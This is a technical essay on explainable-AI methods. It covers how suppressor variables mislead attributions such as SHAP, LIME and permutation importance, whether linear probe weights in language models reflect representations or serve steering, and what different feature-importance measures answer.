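In an ordinary least-squares model, the errors are uncorrelated with every feature the model uses, so a feature's covariance with the model's output equals its covariance with the outcome. An analyst could therefore compute the pattern without fitting the model.

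A feature can also have a nonzero pattern value when its weight is zero. If we add a third feature, x₃ = s + e, where e is independent noise, the exact predictor is still x₁ − x₂, so the weight of x₃ is zero. But the covariance of x₃ with the output is Var s, the same as for x₁. So x₂ ranks above x₃ by weight but below it by pattern.

Brain researchers still use the method, and MNE-Python, a standard software package for brain recordings, includes it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its classifiers' weights to patterns this way because classifiers often give weight to sources that have no relevant signal. It uses only the size of each pattern value, since the sign can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes are labelled.

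### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether explanation methods can tell real signals from suppressors. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The signal that separates the two classes appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appears in the upper left and upper right corners. Every pixel also contains noise that is correlated with the noise in other pixels. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right corner, which contains no signal, to remove the distractor from the upper left.

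They judged each method by its AUC, which here measures how well its scores separate the pixels with a signal from those without one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, the pattern and three related methods came close to an AUC of 1. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP even gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor.

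The successes are less impressive than they look, though the failures are real. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically related to the class, which is just what the pattern measures in linear data like these. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which also did well, are supposed to explain single images, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that the methods' maps for one image closely matched those for the whole dataset and hardly resembled the image itself. They also say that their numerical results may not carry over to other fields, where suppressors may matter more or less.

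*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) replaces the simulations with formulas. In its model, the two features have noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, and only the first feature contains the signal. The suppressor's weight in the best classifier is then −cσ₁/σ₂ times the informative feature's weight. It is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it is largest when the informative feature is much noisier than the suppressor. The table gives the paper's main results, with reasons that also apply to x₁ − x₂.

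| Method | Credits the suppressor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | For a linear model, it equals the weights |
| Partial dependence | Yes | The slope of the curve is the weight |
| Permutation importance | Yes | A shuffled x₂ no longer cancels the noise in x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Weight × distance from the baseline |
| SHAP with independent replacement | Yes | Weight × distance from the average |
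| Shapley values with realistic replacement | Yes | Knowing x₂ changes the best estimate based on x₁ |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that flips the decision) | Yes | The smallest change alters both features |
| Pattern | No | x₂ is uncorrelated with the output |
| M-plot (average output among cases with the same x₂) | No | The average is the same for every x₂ |

Realistic replacement may be the most surprising method to give x₂ credit, because it respects the correlations in the data. Suppose s and d are normally distributed with variances of 1, and that x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, so the output is 2. When only x₁ is known, the average output is 1, because on average half of the reading is noise. Adding x₂ = 0 shows that there was no noise, and the output rises to 2. When only x₂ is known, the average output stays at 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 1 and 0,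 so x₂ gets 0.5 and x₁ gets the other 1.5. With independent replacement, x₂ would get 0 in this case, because it equals its average.

Wilming and colleagues say that the methods that pass do so because they use the data's correlations. Realistic replacement also uses those correlations but doesn't pass, so they can't be the whole reason. The methods that pass evaluate x₂ by itself, while realistic replacement also measures what x₂ adds to x₁. The paper also lists a version of Shapley values based on R² among the successes, but only when it is computed with a shortcut that avoids retraining. Under the paper's formula, the suppressor gets a nonzero score when the analyst trains a separate model for each set of features.

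### Converting local weights into patterns

LIME has the same fault as a linear model because its explanation is a linear model, fitted to the black box's outputs near one input. If the black box computes x₁ − x₂, the fit is perfect and LIME returns the coefficients 1 and −1, unless it penalises them. Drawing more realistic samples or changing their weights would not change these coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a model that predicts flu. LIME highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses this explanation to decide whether to trust the model. Wilming and colleagues object that the doctor can't take a highlighted symptom as evidence about flu, because the symptom might be a suppressor.

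Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts with the weights w from LIME or a similar method. It then takes real training cases, computes the local model's output ỹ for each, and gives more weight to cases close to the input being explained. The corrected score of feature j is

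aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a penalty that keeps the estimate stable. This is the pattern formula applied to a neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues use the local model's output instead of the true outcomes because they want to explain the model and not just the task.

In their example, the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The model can cancel d by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ looks as important as x₁. But the covariance of x₃ with the local model's output is Var d × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0, and its corrected score is zero.

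That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the method gives nearby cases more weight. This matters because features that are correlated overall may hardly be correlated among cases close to one point. If s and d in the x₁ − x₂ example are normally distributed with variance 1, and the weight of a case falls off with distance along a bell curve of standard deviation h, then without the penalty the corrected score of x₂ is −1/(1 + h²) times that of x₁. The score of the suppressor, x₂, is therefore 10% of the size of x₁'s for h = 3, 50% for h = 1 and 90% for h = ⅓. The correction works best over wide neighbourhoods, where a linear model is usually a poor approximation of a complicated one.

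Gjølbye and colleagues first tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of images in which Tetris-like shapes determine the class and smoothed background noise creates suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the gradient methods on the non-linear tasks. As they increased the share of correlated noise in one task, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal remained stable. But when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the model, so a good score on that task doesn't show that a method explains the model.

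The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions whose shape determined the class. The table gives two errors. One is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The other is the share of importance outside the lesions.

| | Distance, all regions | Share outside, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share outside, top regions |
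|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal had the shortest distance only when the researchers ignored every region that scored 0.9 or less out of a maximum of 1. Even then, integrated gradients placed less of its importance outside the lesions, though its results varied widely from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. PatternLocal does improve on LIME, the method it was designed to correct.

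The tuning also favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to adjust, while LIME had one and several competitors had none. The researchers chose each method's settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the true answers on a separate set of images. Those answers aren't available in a real application.

Another possible remedy is to change the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated, reduces the importance assigned to suppressors. The type of whitening should matter. In the two-feature example, subtracting from x₁ whatever x₂ predicts leaves s and d as the new features (apart from scale), and d then gets a weight of zero. A common alternative changes all the features as little as possible. If s and d have equal variances, this method mixes some of s into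 the second feature, which still gets a weight half as large as the first feature's.

*Feature salience* (2026) finds that "feature salience - not task-informativeness" drives explanations of image classifiers, where task-informativeness is how much information a feature gives about the class. It discusses a watermark that overlaps the object in a photo. If the watermark is equally common in every class, a good model may still detect it to subtract it from the object. If the watermark appears mostly on photos of ships, a model may use it as a sign of a ship and fail on photos without it. A heatmap could highlight the watermark in both cases, although only the second model has a fault.

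### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

Wilming and colleagues propose that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome. They argue that people assume such a relationship whenever they see a feature highlighted. In the later paper, they imagine a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a heatmap and ignores the others, so that a misleading map strengthens the pathologist's mistaken beliefs. Like Hooker and Mentch, they object to tests that change one correlated feature without changing the others.

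The opposing argument is that the model does use x₂. If a clerk records an ill man as a woman, his score in the blood-marker model drops from 1 to −⅓, and the model classifies him as healthy. An explanation that gave sex a score of zero would not show this. Researchers who take this view prefer to compute Shapley values with independent replacement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this method as "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and co-authors argued for it in 2020 by showing that realistic replacement is flawed.

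*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications with real data, one of them a large American health survey, to argue that neither kind of replacement is right in general and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. This does not settle the argument about suppressors, because both kinds of replacement credit them. In this paper, "true to the data" means respecting the correlations between features, so a suppressor gets credit for what it adds to the others. The phrase could also describe the rule that Wilming and colleagues propose, which depends on whether the feature is related to the outcome by itself.

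That rule is too strict for many non-linear problems. Suppose a light is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The position of either switch alone is unrelated to the light, so under the rule, both switches would count as unimportant, even though together they determine whether the light is on. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the dependencies between features may contain information, and say that future work needs definitions for such cases.

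Later benchmarks depart from the rule. In one of the XAI-TRIS tasks, two shapes appear in every image, each either bright or dark, and the class depends on whether they match. No single pixel is related to the class, so the rule would exclude them all. The benchmark counts the pixels in the shapes as important because the designers put the signal there, which is information nobody has with real data.

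For linear models, the two sides disagree mainly about what "important" means, since they can agree on every fact in the table below. The last row adds a second blood test. Its result rises with the disease, but the model doesn't use it because the first two features are enough.

| Feature | Does changing it change the output? | Is it related to the disease by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Yes | Yes |
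| Sex | Yes | No |
| Second blood test | No | Yes |

The middle column is useful to people responsible for the model. A hospital can learn from it that sex must be recorded correctly, and that the model may fail for patients whose baseline isn't typical of their recorded sex. People who study the disease can use the last column, which shows that a researcher looking for new markers should follow up the second blood test, and that a health service has no reason to screen one sex more than the other.

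An auditor who saw only one of the columns might remove sex from the model, either because its large coefficient looks like a sign of discrimination or because it is unrelated to the disease and so seems useless. Without sex, the best cut-off on the marker is either between 10 and 13, which classifies every healthy woman as ill, or between 14 and 17, which misses every ill man.

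## Do a linear probe's weights show how a language model represents a concept?

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose features are a network's activations. Researchers train probes to detect concepts such as truthfulness inside language models. A probe's weights are a filter for detecting the concept, so they don't necessarily show how the model represents it. A large weight may only cancel noise in other activations.

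Many researchers also use probe weights to change a model's behaviour, by shifting its activations in the direction of the weights. Recent experiments suggest that the weights that best detect a concept are usually not the ones that best change the model's behaviour.

### Probing and steering

To train a probe for truthfulness, researchers collect statements labelled true or false and run a language model on each one. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, which gives a list h of several thousand numbers per statement. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

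w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is high for true statements and low for false ones, and test the probe on new statements. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

Steering adds a list of numbers of the same length, called a direction, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. The later layers then work with the altered activations. One form is

h → h + a‖h‖v,

where v is a direction of length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength. With a = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activations it alters.

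There is good reason to expect the same direction to work for both detecting a concept and changing how the model represents it. Suppose the activations of true statements differ from those of false ones by a fixed shift, and random noise is equally large in every direction. The best probe then measures how far the activations lie along the shift. Adding the shift also turns the activations of a typical false statement into those of a typical true one.

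Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many are correlated. A probe improves by avoiding the noisy directions, but the model's later layers don't necessarily respond most strongly to changes that avoid those directions.

### The discriminant and its pattern

Let Δμ be the difference of means, the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary among examples of the same class. A good probe keeps the two classes' average scores far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximises

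(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σ_W w must be a multiple of Δμ. The scale of w makes no difference, so we can take

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. In that case, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction given enough data.

The pattern of these weights is Σw, where Σ is the covariance over all the examples. If a share π of the examples have the concept, the gap between the class averages adds to the variation within classes:

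Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying by w gives

Σw = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ.

The bracket is a single positive number, so the pattern points exactly along the difference of means.

Suppose a concept raises one activation by 2 and doesn't affect a second. Within each class, the activations' variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The difference of means is (2, 0), and the discriminant weights are proportional to (1, −1). With normal noise, the discriminant scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it 92% of the time, compared with 84% when the difference of means is used as the probe.

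Which direction steers better depends on the rest of the model. If the later layers use only the first activation, a push of length 1 along the difference of means raises it by 1, while a push of length 1 along the weights raises it by 0.71. But if the later layers subtract the second activation from the first, as the probe does, the push along the difference of means raises the result by 1, and the push along the weights raises it by 1.41. The activations and labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to steer the model to find out which direction works better.

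### Weights and patterns in 150 probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared weights with patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. They copied the activations at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled those activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't.

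Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe to predict this label for each task at three layers of each model, 150 probes in total. At the layers they focused on, the average AUC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A probe might achieve this just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning, since early activations recover the answer more often. To check, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so the original probes were detecting more than position.

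The table gives median cosines between directions. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of retrained probes | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of retrained probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

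The weights were therefore about 73 and 77 degrees away from the pattern. The close match between the pattern and the difference of means is less surprising, because it roughly follows from the algebra.

For the last two rows, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, yet their weights still differed noticeably. The pattern hardly changed, and they conclude that the direction along which the two classes differ is a stable property of each task and layer. This makes it useful as a reproducible description, but an average over many examples tends to be stable whether or not the model uses it, so stability does not show that the model uses this direction.

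Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute the low cosines to noise cancelling, but unequal variances could also produce them. Suppose two activations have independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the concept raises each by one standard deviation. The difference of means is (1, 10) and the discriminant weights are (1, 0.1). Their cosine is 0.20, even though neither weight cancels any noise. The researchers trained the probes on standardised activations but compared the directions in the original units, so differences in scale may partly explain the low cosines. Either way, the weights are a poor guide to how much each activation changes with the concept.

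### Steering at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance of an activation. In the two-activation example, τ is 1.5, and the direction moves from (1, −1) at λ = 0 to (1, −0.4) at τ and (1, −0.06) at 10τ.

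They computed 14 such directions for each of two concepts in three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the true answer's probability relative to that of the most probable false answer. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how steering changed the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

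Stronger steering usually changes the target behaviour more, but it also disturbs the model's other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at equal side effects. They steered the model at six strengths and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then interpolated to estimate each direction's steering effect at the same divergence.

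The best probes had λ near τ and an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means was a much worse detector, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ, in all six combinations of model and concept. When side effects were equal, the direction at λ = τ changed truthfulness only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model with a shorter series of six directions. The best steering directions lay nearer the difference of means than the best probes in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of these, the range of near-best steering directions did not overlap the range of near-best probes. The one exception among the 60 was an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means had almost no effect on truthfulness. The 60 combinations come from three models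 and two datasets, so their results are not independent.

A simple approximation explains most of the result, which is that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects behaviour. The directions near the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard for the same side effects. A direction with a cosine of 0.25, pushed 1.3 times as hard, would have about a third of the effect of the difference of means itself. The approximation correctly located the best steering directions in all six main cases, but it predicted the size of the effects less well, particularly in Gemma.

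Under the same approximation, an intermediate direction could steer better than the difference of means if its side effects were small enough to allow a harder push. With a cosine of 0.9 and a push 1.3 times as hard, it would have 1.17 times the effect. For sentiment, intermediate directions beat the difference of means by 27% to 56%. Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction on half of the test reviews and measured its advantage on the other half, so the gain was not just luck from picking the best of 14 directions.

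But most of that gain depended on a mismatch between the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain fell to 3% in Llama and 31% in Qwen, and disappeared in Gemma. In all six combinations, the best steering directions were still nearer the difference of means than the best probes were. We can therefore be fairly confident that directions near that end of the series work better for steering, but not that any particular mixture is best.

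The study has some limits as evidence about probes in general. Sadeghi and Becker calculated directions from the formula, but people usually train probes by logistic regression, which can give a different direction when there are fewer examples than activations. Equal side effects on neutral sentences also don't guarantee equal disruption of the task.

In a third test, probe directions did almost as well as the difference of means. The concept was whether a model could correctly answer a trivia question, and steering was meant to make it reply "I don't know". On questions where the model had given inconsistent wrong answers, the difference of means raised the rate of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while the probe directions raised it by 32, 28 and 18. The best probes for this concept lay between 3τ and 32τ, closer to the difference of means than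 the best probes for truthfulness were, which may be why they steered so well.

### Moving a probe to another model

A change of units affects weights and steering directions in opposite ways. Recording an activation in a unit one-tenth the size divides its weight by ten, as in any linear model, but multiplies the steering push by ten.

The same difference matters when researchers transfer a concept between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that estimate one model's activations from another's on neutral text. They used the map from model A to model B to move a steering direction from A to B, but the map from B to A to move a probe, because B's activations have to be converted into estimates of A's before A's probe can be applied to them. The new probe's weights are the transpose of the B-to-A map times the old weights.

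The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the second model's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The evidence is weak, though, because the percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

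### When the difference of means is unreliable

The difference of means describes a concept only if the two groups of examples differ in nothing else. If the true statements in a dataset are also longer than the false ones, their difference of means mixes truth with length. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a second condition, that the activations must change in a fixed direction when the concept changes. It also says that a probe's weights may point in another direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately.

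Fel and colleagues met the first condition in a test on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photos of birds with land or water backgrounds. An image model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so the model could use the background instead of the bird. They placed 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the differences in activations, which gave a direction for the background alone. They then penalised the model for responding to changes along this direction. The difference of means worked better for this purpose than the probes they tried.

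Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering with a difference of means works for some behaviours and not for others. He used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question gives a pair of activations, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't. The steering direction is the difference between the two activations, averaged over all the pairs.

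Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. When they don't, their average can represent the individual pairs badly. If half the differences are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from all of them. If the second half are (−1, 0) instead, the average is zero. Steering was also more reliable when the examples with and without the behaviour were better separated along the steering direction. Researchers can check both measures before steering, because both are computed from activations alone.

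Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His results fit that explanation, but noisy or badly chosen pairs could also make the differences inconsistent. He also found that seven ways of writing the prompts produced distinct directions for the same behaviour, with similar overall performance. So a direction that steers well may not be the only one that does.

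### Readable, used and changeable

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the probe's weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the activations | Accuracy on new examples, compared with control probes | One combination of activations that reads it |
| The model uses the concept | The output changes when only the concept changes inside the model | Nothing by themselves |
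| This direction changes the behaviour | Steering with it, compared with random directions at equal side effects | A candidate to test |

Even for the first claim, the evidence is the probe's accuracy, not its weights. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. In one Waterbirds experiment, Fel and colleagues applied a method that removes the information a linear classifier can use at one layer. A retrained linear probe could then barely detect the background, with an AUC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

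The Waterbirds results also show that a model can encode readable information without relying on it. After ordinary training, accuracy was only 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. The penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, so the model no longer depended much on the background. Yet with three of the penalties, the original background direction still detected land and water almost perfectly. Similarly, the language models that Zhong and colleagues trained to judge cars encoded a car's condition whether or not their rule used it.

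Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a push, but the model may never produce such a push itself. Comparing the direction with random ones helps show whether it matters. In the trivia test, random pushes with equal side effects raised the rate of "I don't know" by 7 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma, far less than the difference of means did. This is good evidence for the third claim, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to answer.

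A concept can also be readable even when researchers cannot find a direction shared across questions that changes the behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from its recovering activations minus half of its failed ones. They rotated the activations at the end of the prompt to point in that direction, and the model answered without first writing out its full reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. But the researchers needed the correct answers to label the activations, so each direction may simply encode the answer to its question.

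When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than without steering. Yet a single probe per task had detected recovering activations well in nearly every task. Mehrafarin and Konstas call steering with the average the most favourable test of a shared direction, because they built each average from the same questions they tested it on. But the test was harsh in one way, because the full rotation made the activations at that position point the same way for every question, which erased most of the differences between questions. A smaller push that kept those differences might have worked better.

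## Which measure answers which question about importance?

A probe's weights and its pattern describe the same classifier, but they can give the same activation very different scores because they measure different things. Other common measures of importance can disagree for the same reason. A two-feature example shows how much the scores can differ.

### Eight measures on one example

In the earlier suppressor example, the features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the outcome and d is a disturbance. Suppose s and d are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts s perfectly.

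| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 | How much does the output change if the feature rises by one unit and the other stays fixed? |
| Standardised coefficient | 1.41 | −1 | How much does it change if the feature rises by one standard deviation? |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 | Is the feature related to the outcome by itself? |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | How much worse does this model predict if someone scrambles the feature? |
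| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1 | How much does this model rely on information that only this feature provides? |
| Drop-and-refit | 1 | 0.5 | How much worse would a new model predict without the feature? |
| Division of R² over orderings | 0.75 | 0.25 | What is the feature's share of the explained variation, if features split the credit for what they explain together? |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | How strongly does the signal appear in the feature? |

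The coefficients are taken directly from the model. The features have standard deviations of √2 and 1, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised coefficients are 1.41 and −1. The covariance of x₁ with s is 1, and dividing by √2 gives a correlation of 0.71. The covariance of x₂ with s is 0, so their correlation is also 0. Shuffling a feature replaces its value with an independent one from the same distribution. The squared difference between two such values averages twice the feature's variance, or 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The pattern is each feature's covariance with the output divided by the output's variance of 1, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

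Depending on the measure, x₂ is as important as x₁, about 70%, half or a third as important, or not important at all.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the other features, so it avoids the unrealistic inputs that ordinary shuffling creates. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes several ways to do this. If the other features take only a few values, the analyst can swap the feature's values between cases that match on all the others. Such matches are rare when the other features are numerous or continuous.

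In that case the analyst can use a regression to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. For x₁, the best prediction from x₂ is x₂, and the error is s. After shuffling, x₁ becomes s′ + d, where s′ comes from another case. The model returns s′ instead of s, and the squared difference averages 2. For x₂, the best prediction from x₁ is x₁/2. The error has a variance of ½, so shuffling it raises the model's average squared error by 1.

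This takes one extra regression per feature, which *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) admits may look odd, since permuting is meant to avoid training more models. But the extra regressions can be simple, and the model under study stays the same. The method assumes that the regressions' errors have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. If incomes vary much more among 60-year-olds than among 20-year-olds, shuffling the errors will give some 20-year-olds impossible incomes. *xplainfi* offers alternatives, including a normal distribution, which is fast but handles only numerical features, and a type of random forest, which also handles categories but takes more computation.

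Conditional permutation measures only how much a model relies on information that a feature provides beyond the other features. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a model predicts promotions from age and wealth, and the question is how much it relies on what wealth reveals beyond age. If two features are exact copies of each other, both score zero, even if the model's predictions depend entirely on them.

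### Dropping a feature and refitting

Drop-and-refit, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' errors. Without x₁, only d remains, which doesn't help predict s, so the best prediction is the average of s and the squared error is its variance, 1. Without x₂, the best prediction is x₁/2, with a squared error of 0.5. The full model makes no errors, so the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

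The scores from refitting without each feature are exactly half the scores from conditional permutation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that this always holds for squared error if the model is the best possible predictor. A refitted model predicts the average outcome given the remaining features. Conditional permutation instead gives the original model a random draw of the missing feature, and the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the squared difference between one draw and the mean. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that the two methods are comparable, although textbooks often treat them as answering different questions.

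The difference still matters for an actual model, which is never the best possible predictor. Fisher and colleagues object that drop-and-refit compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature. For instance, the bank's current model relies on the card limit even if a retrained one could do without it. Drop-and-refit also requires the training data and the training procedure, so an auditor who can only query a model cannot use it.

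The analyst must retrain the model once for each feature, and each new model adds its own errors. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), the error in the importance score depends on how well the analyst estimated the smaller models. A score can be negative if the smaller model happens to predict better than the full one.

Correlation between features lowers the scores. When a linear model is the best possible predictor, a feature's score is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. Here the score is 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × ½ = ½ for x₂. Some statisticians call this a distortion and divide by that part of the variance, which restores a score of 1 for both features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether to make this correction depends on the purpose. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor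 area carry much of the same information. Lower scores for both are appropriate for someone interested in what each adds, but not for someone who just wants useful predictors.

### Dividing R² over orderings

In the example, R² (the share of the outcome's variation explained) is 0.5 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. If x₁ enters the regression first, it adds 0.5, and x₂ then adds the other 0.5. If x₂ enters first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

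Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this division in a 1980 textbook, and Grömping later reviewed it alongside alternatives. It gives each feature its Shapley value, with R² as the quantity being divided. Budescu's 1993 dominance analysis uses the same gains in R² but also offers a stricter comparison, in which one feature dominates another only if it adds more to every set of the remaining features.

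The main advantage of dividing R² among the features is that the shares add up to R². The drop-and-refit scores in the example add up to 1.5, although R² cannot exceed 1, because removing either feature also removes what the two explain only together. Drop-and-refit has the opposite problem with exact copies, which both score zero. Dividing R² gives each copy an equal share of the credit.

As with other Shapley values, the exact calculation covers every set of features, here with one regression each, so analysts with many features usually sample orders at random. With 100 orders, the analyst evaluates at most 3,001 sets. SAGE, a related method, extends the division to other models and measures of error. It avoids refitting by keeping a single model and averaging over the features outside each set. But every set still requires an estimate, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that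 errors in the estimates for all possible sets enter the final score.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the division gives credit to features that add nothing. In their example, the outcome is a multiple of one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The second feature explains 36% of the variation on its own and 0% once the first is included, so its share is the average, 18%, even though the outcome doesn't depend on it. They consider this a serious fault in scientific work because it can lead to false discoveries.

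The division can also rank a feature that the model doesn't use above one that is necessary for its accuracy. Suppose we add a third feature, x₃ = s + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 1. The model x₁ − x₂ is still perfect, so dropping x₃ doesn't reduce accuracy. But the shares are now 0.53 for x₁, 0.19 for x₂ and 0.28 for x₃. This ranking is reasonable for someone who may have only some of the features, because x₃ is useful by itself. It would mislead an engineer who has all three and wants to know which can be removed without reducing accuracy.

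### Importance across many good models

All these measures give one number per feature, but many models may predict almost equally well while relying on different features. If y = 2x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ all predict y perfectly. If x₁ has a variance of 1, shuffling it raises their mean squared errors by 8, 2 and 0 respectively. The importance an analyst reports for x₁ therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

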